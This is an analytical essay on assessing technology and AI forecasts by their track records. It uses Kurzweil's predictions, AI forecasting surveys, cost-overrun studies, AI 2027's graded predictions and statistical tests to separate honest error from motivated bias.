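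The two men were the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, so they had some stake in showing that long-range forecasts are good enough to guide research spending. They acknowledge the main weakness, that they didn't count the technologies nobody predicted.

Some subjects seem easier to forecast than others. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for sensing, computing and communications and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel graded 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had forecast in 1967 would arrive by 2000. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. Albright thought these were easier to forecast because steady trends in cost and power were already visible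 in 1967.

Fye and colleagues also found that computing and robotics forecasts were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. Of the nine features they tested, only the forecasting method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related study for the Pentagon, which found that extrapolating measured trends predicted dates more accurately than asking for opinions.

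Different graders can score the same person's predictions very differently, as happened with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains many predictions for 2009. Kurzweil put his own score at 102 out of 108, or at 127 out of 147. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong split the predictions into 172 and had nine volunteers grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42% true or weakly true. A separate group, recruited through a volunteering site, gave those ratings to only 30%.

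Readers of the results suggested several reasons for the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers'. Kurzweil may think new technologies are more widespread than they are, while volunteers may not have heard of the latest ones. One reader thought he also called things "common" as soon as they were on sale, however rare or expensive. The number of predictions also depends on how the grader divides the text. For example, the bold claim that "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" was false, but the next sentence, which said that local roads were still mostly conventional, was easy to get right.

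Defenders argued that Kurzweil deserves credit for predictions that came true a few years late, but his own reason for studying technological change would make that hard for him to accept. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he says he took up the subject because technology businesses mostly fail through bad timing.

Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance, given how specific the predictions were, but he had no baseline to prove it. A commenter suggested creating one by asking ordinary people, as soon as a futurist publishes a list, which predictions they expect to come true, then comparing their scores with the futurist's ten years later.

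### AI forecasts before 2020

In the classic study of AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected statements going back to the 1950s. Among those that gave a date for human-level AI, the most common forecast was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when it was made. Experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. The pattern is a good reason to distrust such dates, but Armstrong and Sotala couldn't grade forecasts that were not yet due.

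Armstrong and Sotala also sorted predictions by type, which helps anyone compiling a record. Many predictions are conditional. In 1994, for example, the economist Robin Hanson argued that if human-level AI were cheap to run and easy to copy, it would cause mass unemployment. A grader would be wrong to mark that false because unemployment stayed low, since nobody had built such an AI.

### The State of AI Report and the AI Digest survey

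Since 2018 Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, has ended his annual State of AI Report with predictions for the next twelve months. Each names an event, a threshold and a deadline, and the next year's report grades it with a short justification. Of the 69 graded, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses and 57% if they get half credit. The gap was wider for the forecasts in the 2025 report, which got two hits, five partial hits and three misses, or 20% without partial credit and 45% with it.

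The report's team grades the forecasts itself, and tells readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion". The larger problem is that the forecasts don't include probabilities. A hit rate of 48% would be excellent for events with a one-in-five chance and poor for events that everybody expected. The team says most of its events were unlikely, which is plausible, but it gives no baseline.

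With half credit, forecasts about companies' products and the adoption of AI scored highest, at 75%, and those about investment and geopolitics scored lowest, at 38%, but each group had only four forecasts. Many misses were right about the direction but wrong about the date. The 2018 report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. That forecast was a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

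The AI Digest survey asked people at the start of 2025 for numerical forecasts for that year. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with the survey's organisers. The 421 forecasters came mainly through social media and a newsletter, and most were junior. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with what happened. The starting figures for the tests include results from o3, a model that OpenAI had just announced.

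| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
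| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 30. So this group had skill at forecasting benchmarks. Some of its forecasts were too high and others too low.

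The group did worse on effects outside the laboratory. Its revenue forecast fell almost half short of the actual figure, even though its members were probably more bullish about AI than nearly anyone. This was partly because they started from an outdated figure. Epoch AI calculates that if they had started from the correct one, $6.4 billion, and assumed the fastest growth that many forecasters had in mind, they would still have forecast only about $19 billion.

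The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster put the chance of an increase at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so these forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well over the whole survey as people who expected them later, so a year of results couldn't show which group was right about 2030.

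### The 2022 tournament

The best test of forecasters without an obvious stake in AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and they made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

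In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability and the domain experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. Both groups also underestimated scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long texts. Across the four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

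Those four results are weaker evidence than they seem because they aren't independent. Language models improved much faster than people expected, and one such surprise would make all four forecasts wrong.

The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000.

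Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule.

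The institute's most and least accurate short-run forecasters held similar views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run views to trust, but a good record of forecasting next year's benchmarks is little help in choosing between an optimist and a pessimist about the end of the century.

### What a poor score shows

The recent records don't support a general rule that AI forecasts are hype. Car companies named dates that were far too early, and most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded overestimated progress. But the tournament's superforecasters, who had nothing to sell, underestimated it, and keen followers of AI underestimated the industry's revenue. Pushing every AI date back by five years would have improved Zimmer's forecast but made the one about the Olympiad worse.

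A poor score shows that a forecaster lacked skill or was unlucky, and it justifies relying less on their next forecast, but it is weak evidence of motive. If 90% of people with a stake in the answer do worse than a simple trend rule, and 75% of people without one do too, then a poor score has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 in favour of a motive. The 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad is among the worst in any of these records, and it came from people whose main interest was in being accurate. To find a motive, a reader has to check whether the errors tend to be in the direction the forecaster wanted.

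A good score doesn't rule out a motive either. In the Hamilton study, Ed Rendell, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had 15 forecasts right, one wrong and four hedged. The students thought he seemed to recite his party's lines, and attributed much of his accuracy to the party's victories. Senator Lindsey Graham, a friend and adviser of the Republican candidate John McCain, did much the same for the losing side and had 13 right and 27 wrong. If McCain had won, their scores might well have been reversed, even though both men's motives would have been the same.

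The timing of Graham's prediction reveals more than his score. Two days before the election, when polls clearly showed McCain behind, Graham was still predicting that McCain would win. He may have believed it, or he may have been trying to keep Republican voters from staying home. Either way, he was ignoring public evidence, and would have been even if McCain had won.

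## Testing errors and revisions for a consistent lean

A signed error keeps the direction of a miss, which the Brier score loses by squaring the gap between forecast and outcome. If an event happens in 2028, a forecast of 2025 has a signed error of −3 years (too early), and a forecast of 2031 has one of +3 years (too late).

Suppose two analysts each forecast the dates of four events, and a negative error means the forecast was too early. The first analyst's errors are −3, +3, −2 and +2 years, and the second's are −3, −2, −3 and −2. Both miss by an average of 2.5 years, but the first analyst's signed errors average zero and the second's average −2.5. If both own shares in AI companies, only the second analyst's errors lean in the direction that fits their financial interest.

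### Why honest errors should scatter

A forecaster who wants only to be accurate has no reason to keep erring in the same direction. If she notices that events happen 2.5 years later than she predicts, she can add 2.5 years to her next date. Any lean she starts with should therefore shrink as she sees more outcomes, and her errors should scatter around zero.

Some honest forecasting habits also produce errors that lean consistently in one direction. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 15% chance of happening in 2027, 30% in 2028, 20% in 2029, 15% in 2030 and 20% later. When asked for a single year, she names 2028 because it is the most likely. But she thinks there is a 55% chance that the event will happen later and only a 15% chance that it will happen earlier. If she always names the most likely year in forecasts like this one, her dates will tend to be too early, even though she reports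 her beliefs truthfully. Interpreting a run of early dates therefore requires knowing whether they were most likely years or medians, the dates by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening.

### Cost overruns on public works

The best-known attempt to infer a motive from one-sided errors is *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), which examined 258 transport projects worth about $90 billion, from 20 countries and seven decades. It compared the estimated cost at the time of the decision to build with the final cost, adjusted for inflation. Final costs exceeded estimates in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun across the whole sample was 28%. The average was highest for rail, at 45%, and lowest for roads, at 20%. If over- and underestimates were equally likely, the chance of so lopsided a split would be far less than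 one in a billion. Estimates were no better at the end of the seventy years than at the beginning.

The study, subtitled "Error or Lie?", reaches its answer mostly by elimination. Bad data and crude methods should produce errors in both directions, and should have improved over seventy years. Optimism would explain why the errors leaned one way, but the researchers thought professionals would have learned to correct it. The remaining explanation was that planners and promoters misstated costs strategically. They have a reason to make a project look cheap when they want it approved, and in earlier interviews some American transit planners had admitted adjusting their figures. The study concluded that lying was the best explanation.

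The weak step in the argument is inferring that planners lied because they did not learn. A planner may work on only a few big projects in a career, and may have moved on by the time the final bill arrives. On Kunda's account, people who deceive themselves do not notice that they are doing it, so they may not learn either.

In 2013 the transport economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau pointed out that selection alone could produce the pattern. Suppose ten cities each propose a rail line that will really cost $1 billion, and honest engineers give estimates spread evenly between $0.8 billion and $1.2 billion. If the government funds the three that look cheapest, all three will overrun, by 13% to 25%. The overruns will not shrink with time if the government picks the lowest estimates every year. Venture capitalists who back the founders with the earliest dates should expect those dates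 to slip for the same reason.

Two construction researchers, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, criticised the 2002 study more directly in 2018. They argued that costs often rise because the project itself changes after approval, and that the statistics provide no evidence about anyone's intentions. Flyvbjerg and many co-authors replied that year in "Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun", and again in 2019. They defended the estimate at the decision to build as the right baseline because politicians act on that number. But they now attributed overruns to both psychological and political bias, a broader explanation than lying. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), which Flyvbjerg co-wrote, also explains such errors in behavioural terms.

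The 2002 data establish that rail cost estimates lean low. A treasury can correct for this by adding 45% to the next estimate, without knowing whether the engineer was lying or optimistic.

### When one kind of miss costs more

A forecaster may lean on purpose because one kind of error does more harm than the other. For example, a flood forecaster would rather evacuate a town unnecessarily than leave people there during a flood. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, showed how to use a forecaster's errors to estimate how much worse she considers one kind of error than the other.

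In the simplest version, each year of being too early costs her a fixed amount, and each year of being too late costs another fixed amount. She picks the date at which moving it slightly either way would gain her nothing:

chance of being too early × cost of a year too early = chance of being too late × cost of a year too late

Suppose eight of a forecaster's ten dates were too early and two were too late. If she was forecasting as well as she could, then 0.8 × loss per year early = 0.2 × loss per year late, so she behaves as if a date one year too late were four times as bad as a date one year too early. Someone who minds both errors equally would be early about half the time.

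A reader can also use the estimate to work out how far she moved her date and undo the shift. For example, if her honest view is a bell curve centred on 2032 with a standard deviation of four years, a four-to-one ratio leads her to publish a date of about the middle of 2028. Her honest view gives the event only a 20% chance of coming before then.

Ten forecasts are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. A forecaster who minds early and late misses equally would have eight or more early misses out of ten about 5% of the time, and eight or more of either kind about 11% of the time. For a forecaster with eight early misses out of ten, the 95% range for the ratio runs from slightly below 1 to 1 up to nearly 40 to 1.

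The ratio does not show her reason either. A safety researcher might publish early dates because being unprepared would be a disaster, and a founder might publish them because investors don't pay for late ones. Both could have a ratio of four to one. An economist looking at the same errors could also conclude that the forecaster is irrational. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2008) found that standard tests of rationality have little power to distinguish a forecaster who reasons badly from one who reasons well with lopsided costs. In the same economists' 2005 study of IMF and OECD budget deficit forecasts, allowing for lopsided costs could change the verdict on whether the forecasts were rational.

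More data can sometimes distinguish a dislike of being late from motivated belief. If the forecaster always minds being late four times as much as being early, 80% of her dates should be too early, whatever she knew when she made them. Suppose she makes 20 forecasts after good months for AI shares and 20 after bad months, and is too early on 19 of the first group and 13 of the second. That still averages 80%, but the recent performance of AI shares predicts her errors. A constant dislike of being late cannot explain that, but enthusiasm that rises with the value of her portfolio can.

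### Ten misses with one cause

A forecaster who is equally likely to miss high or low has a 1 in 512 chance of missing on the same side in all of ten independent forecasts. But AI forecasts are rarely independent, because one misjudgement about the pace of progress can make them all miss on the same side, as with the four test scores in the 2022 tournament.

Statisticians adjust for correlated errors by calculating an effective number of forecasts. If every pair of n errors has a correlation of ρ, the errors carry about as much information on the average lean as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10 ÷ 5.5, or 1.8. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 1.1. Ten misses on the same side may therefore be no stronger evidence of a lean than one or two independent misses, and two independent, unbiased forecasts would miss on the same side half the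 time.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, later graded his own and others' forecasts against 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He had forecast a score of 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% that September. He had also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year earlier. Both forecasts were far too low. He attributes this largely to one judgement. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, he forecast a rate in between. By the end of 2025 he had corrected this and his forecasts improved, as should happen with an honest forecaster.

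People had accused Todd of believing company hype, but his errors came from expecting AI to progress more slowly than it did. Nearly everyone else he graded also underestimated the pace. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054, but OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Only company leaders mostly expected it to be faster than it was, and Todd thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

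The leaders leaned toward their interests, which counts somewhat against them. But they leaned less than people with no stake did, and they probably knew more, so a reader who had ignored them because of their stake would have ended up further from the truth.

Todd's review leans toward finding forecasts too low, because he wrote it in October 2026 and many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. Forecasts that AI had already passed could be counted as too low, but those that were too high could not be proved wrong until December. The gaps on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too big for this to matter, but it could matter for smaller gaps, and Todd says his own revenue forecast may yet prove too high. The direction of the errors can also change from one period to the next. In the survey about 2025 that Epoch AI analysed, some forecasts were too high and others too low.

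### Revisions that nobody should be able to predict

We can't yet measure the error of a forecast that is decades from its deadline, but its author may have revised it several times. A forecaster who knows she will raise her probability next month already has reason to raise it now. Suppose she is at 60%, and next month's news will take her to either 80% or 40%. If she is reasoning properly, she considers the two equally likely, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If she thought the rise more likely, she should already be above 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected future value equals its current value a martingale.

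Ben, the investor whose wish doubles his odds whenever news arrives, breaks the rule that a forecaster's expected next forecast should equal the current one. If he and the disinterested Anna both stand at 60%, and a test is about to produce either good news, with a likelihood ratio of 2, or bad news, with a ratio of one half, the chance of good news is 53%. Anna will go to 75% or 43%, which averages 60% when weighted by the chance of each result. Ben will go to 86% or stay at 60%, which averages 74%. A reader can therefore predict before the test that Ben's forecast will probably rise. If it rises time after time in the direction of his shares, the series is evidence of a bias that no single forecast could show.

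The same logic applies to a forecaster who keeps making the same prediction. Suppose a chief executive says every January that there is an 80% chance of AI doing all office work within a year, and by the sixth December it has not happened. If she is calibrated, each failure had a 20% chance, so the chance of all six is 0.2⁶, or 1 in 15,625. Correlated errors do not weaken this calculation as they weakened the one about ten misses. She made each forecast knowing that the earlier ones had failed, so each 20% already takes them into account and the six multiply exactly. The evidence can be weaker if the reader picked her out because of her record. Among 1,000 calibrated people who said 80% every year, there would be a 6% chance of finding at least one with such a record.

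A forecast date can recede for good reason. Someone who thinks that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year will always put the median about 6.6 years away, so her date will move back by a year every year until AGI arrives. She would give six years without AGI a probability of 0.9⁶, or 53%. The executive's date also recedes, but her stated confidence counts against her. Even so, it is evidence only of bad calibration, because six years of honestly misjudging the difficulty of office work would look just like six years of hope or salesmanship.

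The rule applies more cleanly to the probability of an event by a fixed date, such as AGI by the end of 2030, than to a median date, because medians tend to drift later for everyone when the event doesn't happen.

### How much a forecast should move

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the rule into a test that doesn't require knowing what news the forecaster saw. It compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in the probability, with the fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 80%, and zero once the answer is known. For anyone who reasons by Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) restates this result as holding however the news is generated.

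The proof takes a line of algebra. When a forecast moves from p to q,

movement − fall in uncertainty = (1 − 2p) × (q − p)

The forecaster cannot predict whether q will be above or below p, so (q − p) averages zero, and so does the right-hand side. The difference is positive when a forecast moves back towards 50% and negative when it moves further away. Someone who swings to extremes and returns therefore has too much movement, while someone like Ben, who drifts from 60% towards certainty, has too little.

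Suppose a forecaster gives an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, then moves to 1 when it happens. The changes are 0.3, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the movement, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.43. Her uncertainty, p(1 − p), fell from 0.25 to 0. The movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.18, which looks like overreaction.

A single path proves little, because an honest forecaster's movement equals her reduction in uncertainty only on average. If she says 80% and then learns the answer, her uncertainty falls by 0.16 either way. If the event happens, as it will four times out of five, her movement is 0.2² = 0.04 and she seems to underreact. If it does not, her movement is 0.8² = 0.64 and she seems to overreact. Her average movement is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which equals the fall in uncertainty. It takes many such paths to distinguish her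 from a forecaster who really overreacts.

Random noise in the stated probabilities also inflates movement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which ran revision tests on AI agents, discusses this problem. If each stated probability is the true belief plus random noise, every revision adds twice the variance of the noise to the expected movement. With noise of five percentage points, that is 0.005 per revision. Monthly updates for two years would add 0.12, nearly half of the 0.25 expected from a rational forecaster who starts at 50%. The same paper also tests whether the forecaster's current probability predicts the direction of the next change. High forecasts that tend to rise further suggest entrenchment, while those that tend to fall suggest overreaction or noise, since a number that noise has pushed up will usually drop next time.

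### How fast *AI 2027* was running

Few people publish enough numerical forecasts with dates for either kind of test, but the AI Futures Project does. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains many figures that anyone could check later, and the group has graded them twice.

The AI Futures Project published the first grades in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). Measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. AI was also speeding up research less than forecast. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, however, reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion.

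The project grades its own predictions, so its choices in grading matter. The mean score across the 15 individual predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%. The project chose a lower figure because seven of the 15 were about computing power and it did not want one subject to dominate. A group that wanted its scenario to look good could easily have argued for the higher average.

The August grade was 70% to 90%, with a headline figure of about 75%. The rise is not a like-for-like comparison, because the group had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow, and some about computing power, which had mostly been on pace. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports the largest miss as public attention to AI, as measured by a poll, and the group wondered whether it should have picked a better measure. Attention stayed in the grade,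 though in the discussion underneath, one member of the group thought they should perhaps have left it out, since public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster.

A pace below 100% means the forecasts erred towards "too early", which is the direction that suits the interests of a group that warns about AI. But *AI 2027* described its authors' most likely year, and their medians were later, so they expected real progress to run somewhat behind the scenario. The note explaining this on the scenario's page dates from November 2025, after the forecasts had slipped, but the caveat itself is older. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published the same month as the scenario, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

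By November 2026 one of the errors had reversed, from overestimating the pace of AI progress in 2025 to underestimating it in 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used an estimate by METR, the testing organisation, to calculate that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times faster than its historical rate. That was five months ahead of the scenario, though the same measure had been behind it in February. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's latest model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

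### The project's changing dates

The table gives median dates for two milestones. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Automated Coder is an earlier milestone that covers only software engineering. Most of the AGI dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The later ones come from the group's quarterly updates, including *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

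| Forecast made | AGI: Kokotajlo | AGI: Lifland | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo | Automated Coder: Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
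| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | – | – |

In November the group also forecast a third milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August the median forecast of Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had been the end of 2028. In November the whole group thought it likely in 2027. Headlines that compare this date with an older one for AGI would exaggerate the change.

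The forecasts also changed meaning in August. Until then, the authors had not agreed on whether to allow for governments slowing AI down. Since August, they have assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, which moves the dates earlier even without any news about AI.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The sheet of interests lists a safety charity's donations, recruits and influence as mostly pushing towards earlier dates. Suppose a charity whose wishes drove its forecasts had a 20% chance of announcing later dates in any year, and one that followed the evidence had a 50% chance. The 2025 revisions would then give a likelihood ratio of 2.5 in favour of the charity following the evidence. The 2026 revisions match the charity's interests, and the project used them in its November update to call for a pause, so they don't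 provide the same support. However, the project gave reasons for them that outsiders can check. In April it cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the strength of new coding models, and in November it cited METR's report. Other forecasters, including the group Sentinel, moved their dates earlier at about the same time, as Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

Kokotajlo's waiting time, measured from the day of the forecast to the date it names, rose and then fell. It was about two and a half years in January 2025, five years in January 2026 and a little over three that April. The executive who says "within a year" every January always has a waiting time of about a year, whatever happens.

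Kokotajlo's medians limit what the probabilities needed for Augenblick and Rabin's test could be, but don't give exact values. His chance of AGI by the end of 2028 was above 50% in January 2025, below it in January 2026, and probably above it again in November 2026. Suppose the probabilities were 60%, 35% and 65% on those dates, with 45% in April 2026. The movement is then 0.11 and the fall in uncertainty only 0.01, so he looks like he changed his forecasts a lot while learning little. If AGI arrives by the end of 2028, the final step to 100% brings the movement to 0.235 and the fall in uncertainty to 0.24, which are almost equal. If it doesn't, the movement reaches 0.535 and he looks like someone who overreacts. We can't use the test to distinguish these cases until the end of 2028, and even then we will have only one series of forecasts.

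A better criticism is that the revisions come in runs. Since January 2025 Kokotajlo has moved his dates later four times in a row and then sooner three times in a row. If each change were equally likely to go either way, seven changes would include at most one reversal 11% of the time. Lifland moved his AGI date sooner five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. Runs like these suggest that forecasters respond to news too slowly, so that each revision makes part of the change the previous one should have made. Lifland's run has an unusual cause. In 2021 he deliberately leaned towards late dates because he thought that people drawn to AI were biased towards early ones, or selected for having them. This correction made his own forecasts lean late, and he spent four years undoing it.

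In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that people were slow to update about November. He thinks many of those who changed their dates after METR's report were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the speed-up for months. He also worries that some have now overshot, and puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If he is right about the slowness, the group discounted the companies' statements about themselves too heavily in this instance.

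Pushing the group's date a little further in the direction of its last change, to exploit the runs, would have worked through most of 2025 but failed in early 2026. In January 2026 this rule would have moved the date later still, but by April the group had moved its dates a year and a half earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), which charts many forecasters' dates, ends with its author doing roughly what the rule prescribes, taking other people's recent moves as a reason to move at once.

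## Comparing forecasters with one another, and words with actions

Errors and revisions take years to accumulate. A reader who can't wait can check whether people who know about as much as the forecaster, but want something different, make the same forecast.

Forecasters who know more about AI usually also have more at stake, but comparing them with a third person can sometimes separate the effects of knowledge and interest. Suppose an engineer at an AI laboratory, who has seen unpublished results and owns shares, expects AGI in 2028, while a professor who has not seen the results and owns no shares expects it in 2036. A safety inspector who has seen the same results but owns no shares expects it in 2031. If all three reason alike, the results account for the five years between the professor and the inspector, and the engineer's interests account for the other three.

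### Analysts whose banks had the client

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter arranges the sale. The underwriter's analysts later advise investors on whether to buy the shares, and so do analysts at other banks. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, compared the two groups for American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991.

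In the first month in which the rules let them comment, the underwriters' analysts issued about 50% more "buy" recommendations than other analysts. The shares that underwriters' analysts recommended then did worse than the shares that other analysts recommended. If the extra recommendations had come from underwriters' closer knowledge of their clients, those shares should have done better.

Michaely and Womack also found that the same banks' recommendations did better when the company was another bank's client, so the underwriters weren't simply bad at judging shares. Honest over-optimism is harder to rule out. A company may choose the bank that thinks most highly of it, so the underwriter's analysts could have been too optimistic before any fee was paid.

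### Company leaders and the LEAP panel

The closest thing to this comparison for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three monthly surveys of 339 computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public. The institute writes resolution criteria in advance and ties part of the pay to accuracy, so panellists have some reason to say what they think.

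The panel expected much less from AI than the leaders of AI companies did. Musk had written that AI was about 100% likely to exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. The average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and writes prize-worthy novels. Amodei had said that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years, while the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030.

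The 23% might partly describe how forecasters expected their colleagues to split, because the question asked how LEAP panellists would judge the world in 2030. The institute revised its report after critics, including titotal, pointed this out, according to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

The industry panellists hardly differed from the economists, though they should have if working in the AI industry made people bullish. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of the four expert groups on 68 forecasts and found statistically significant differences in 32 of the 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. They say this raises questions about the popular idea that AI company employees are especially optimistic.

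The leaders' forecasts may differ from the panel's because the leaders exaggerate for investors and recruits, while their staff, answering a survey that rewards accuracy, don't. The panel's results are consistent with this explanation but can't establish it, because they include no comparison of what the same person says in public and in private.

The leaders may instead be honest but unrepresentative, since someone who expected AI to stall would not found an AI company. The panel includes people as bullish as the founders and people who think such views are absurd. One expert called the rapid scenario "unhinged", while others thought the progress of the previous three years made it reasonable to expect. Murphy and colleagues also chose to quote the leaders' aggressive predictions, which widens the gap a little.

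The third reading is that the panel has too few insiders to show a difference. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 76 industry panellists, of whom only 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. By a rough calculation, a standard test comparing the 76 industry panellists with the 68 economists has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.47 standard deviations between the groups' averages. The 20 insiders are 26% of the industry group, so if the other 56 thought exactly as the economists did, the insiders would have to differ from them by 0.47 ÷ 0.26, or about 1.8 standard deviations, to produce a gap that large. If experts' dates for AGI had a standard deviation of ten years, insiders' dates could be ten years earlier than everybody else's and the test would probably not detect the difference.

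A second survey has the same weakness. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished, and kept 27 AI industry staff after checking that respondents qualified. For most results they combined these with 25 policy researchers. The combined group and the economists both forecast annual American economic growth of 2.5% up to 2030. For the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, the economists' median forecast was 3.5% and the combined group's was 5.3%. People who work on AI may overrate its importance, or economists may underrate it. Forecasts differed much more within each group than between the groups.

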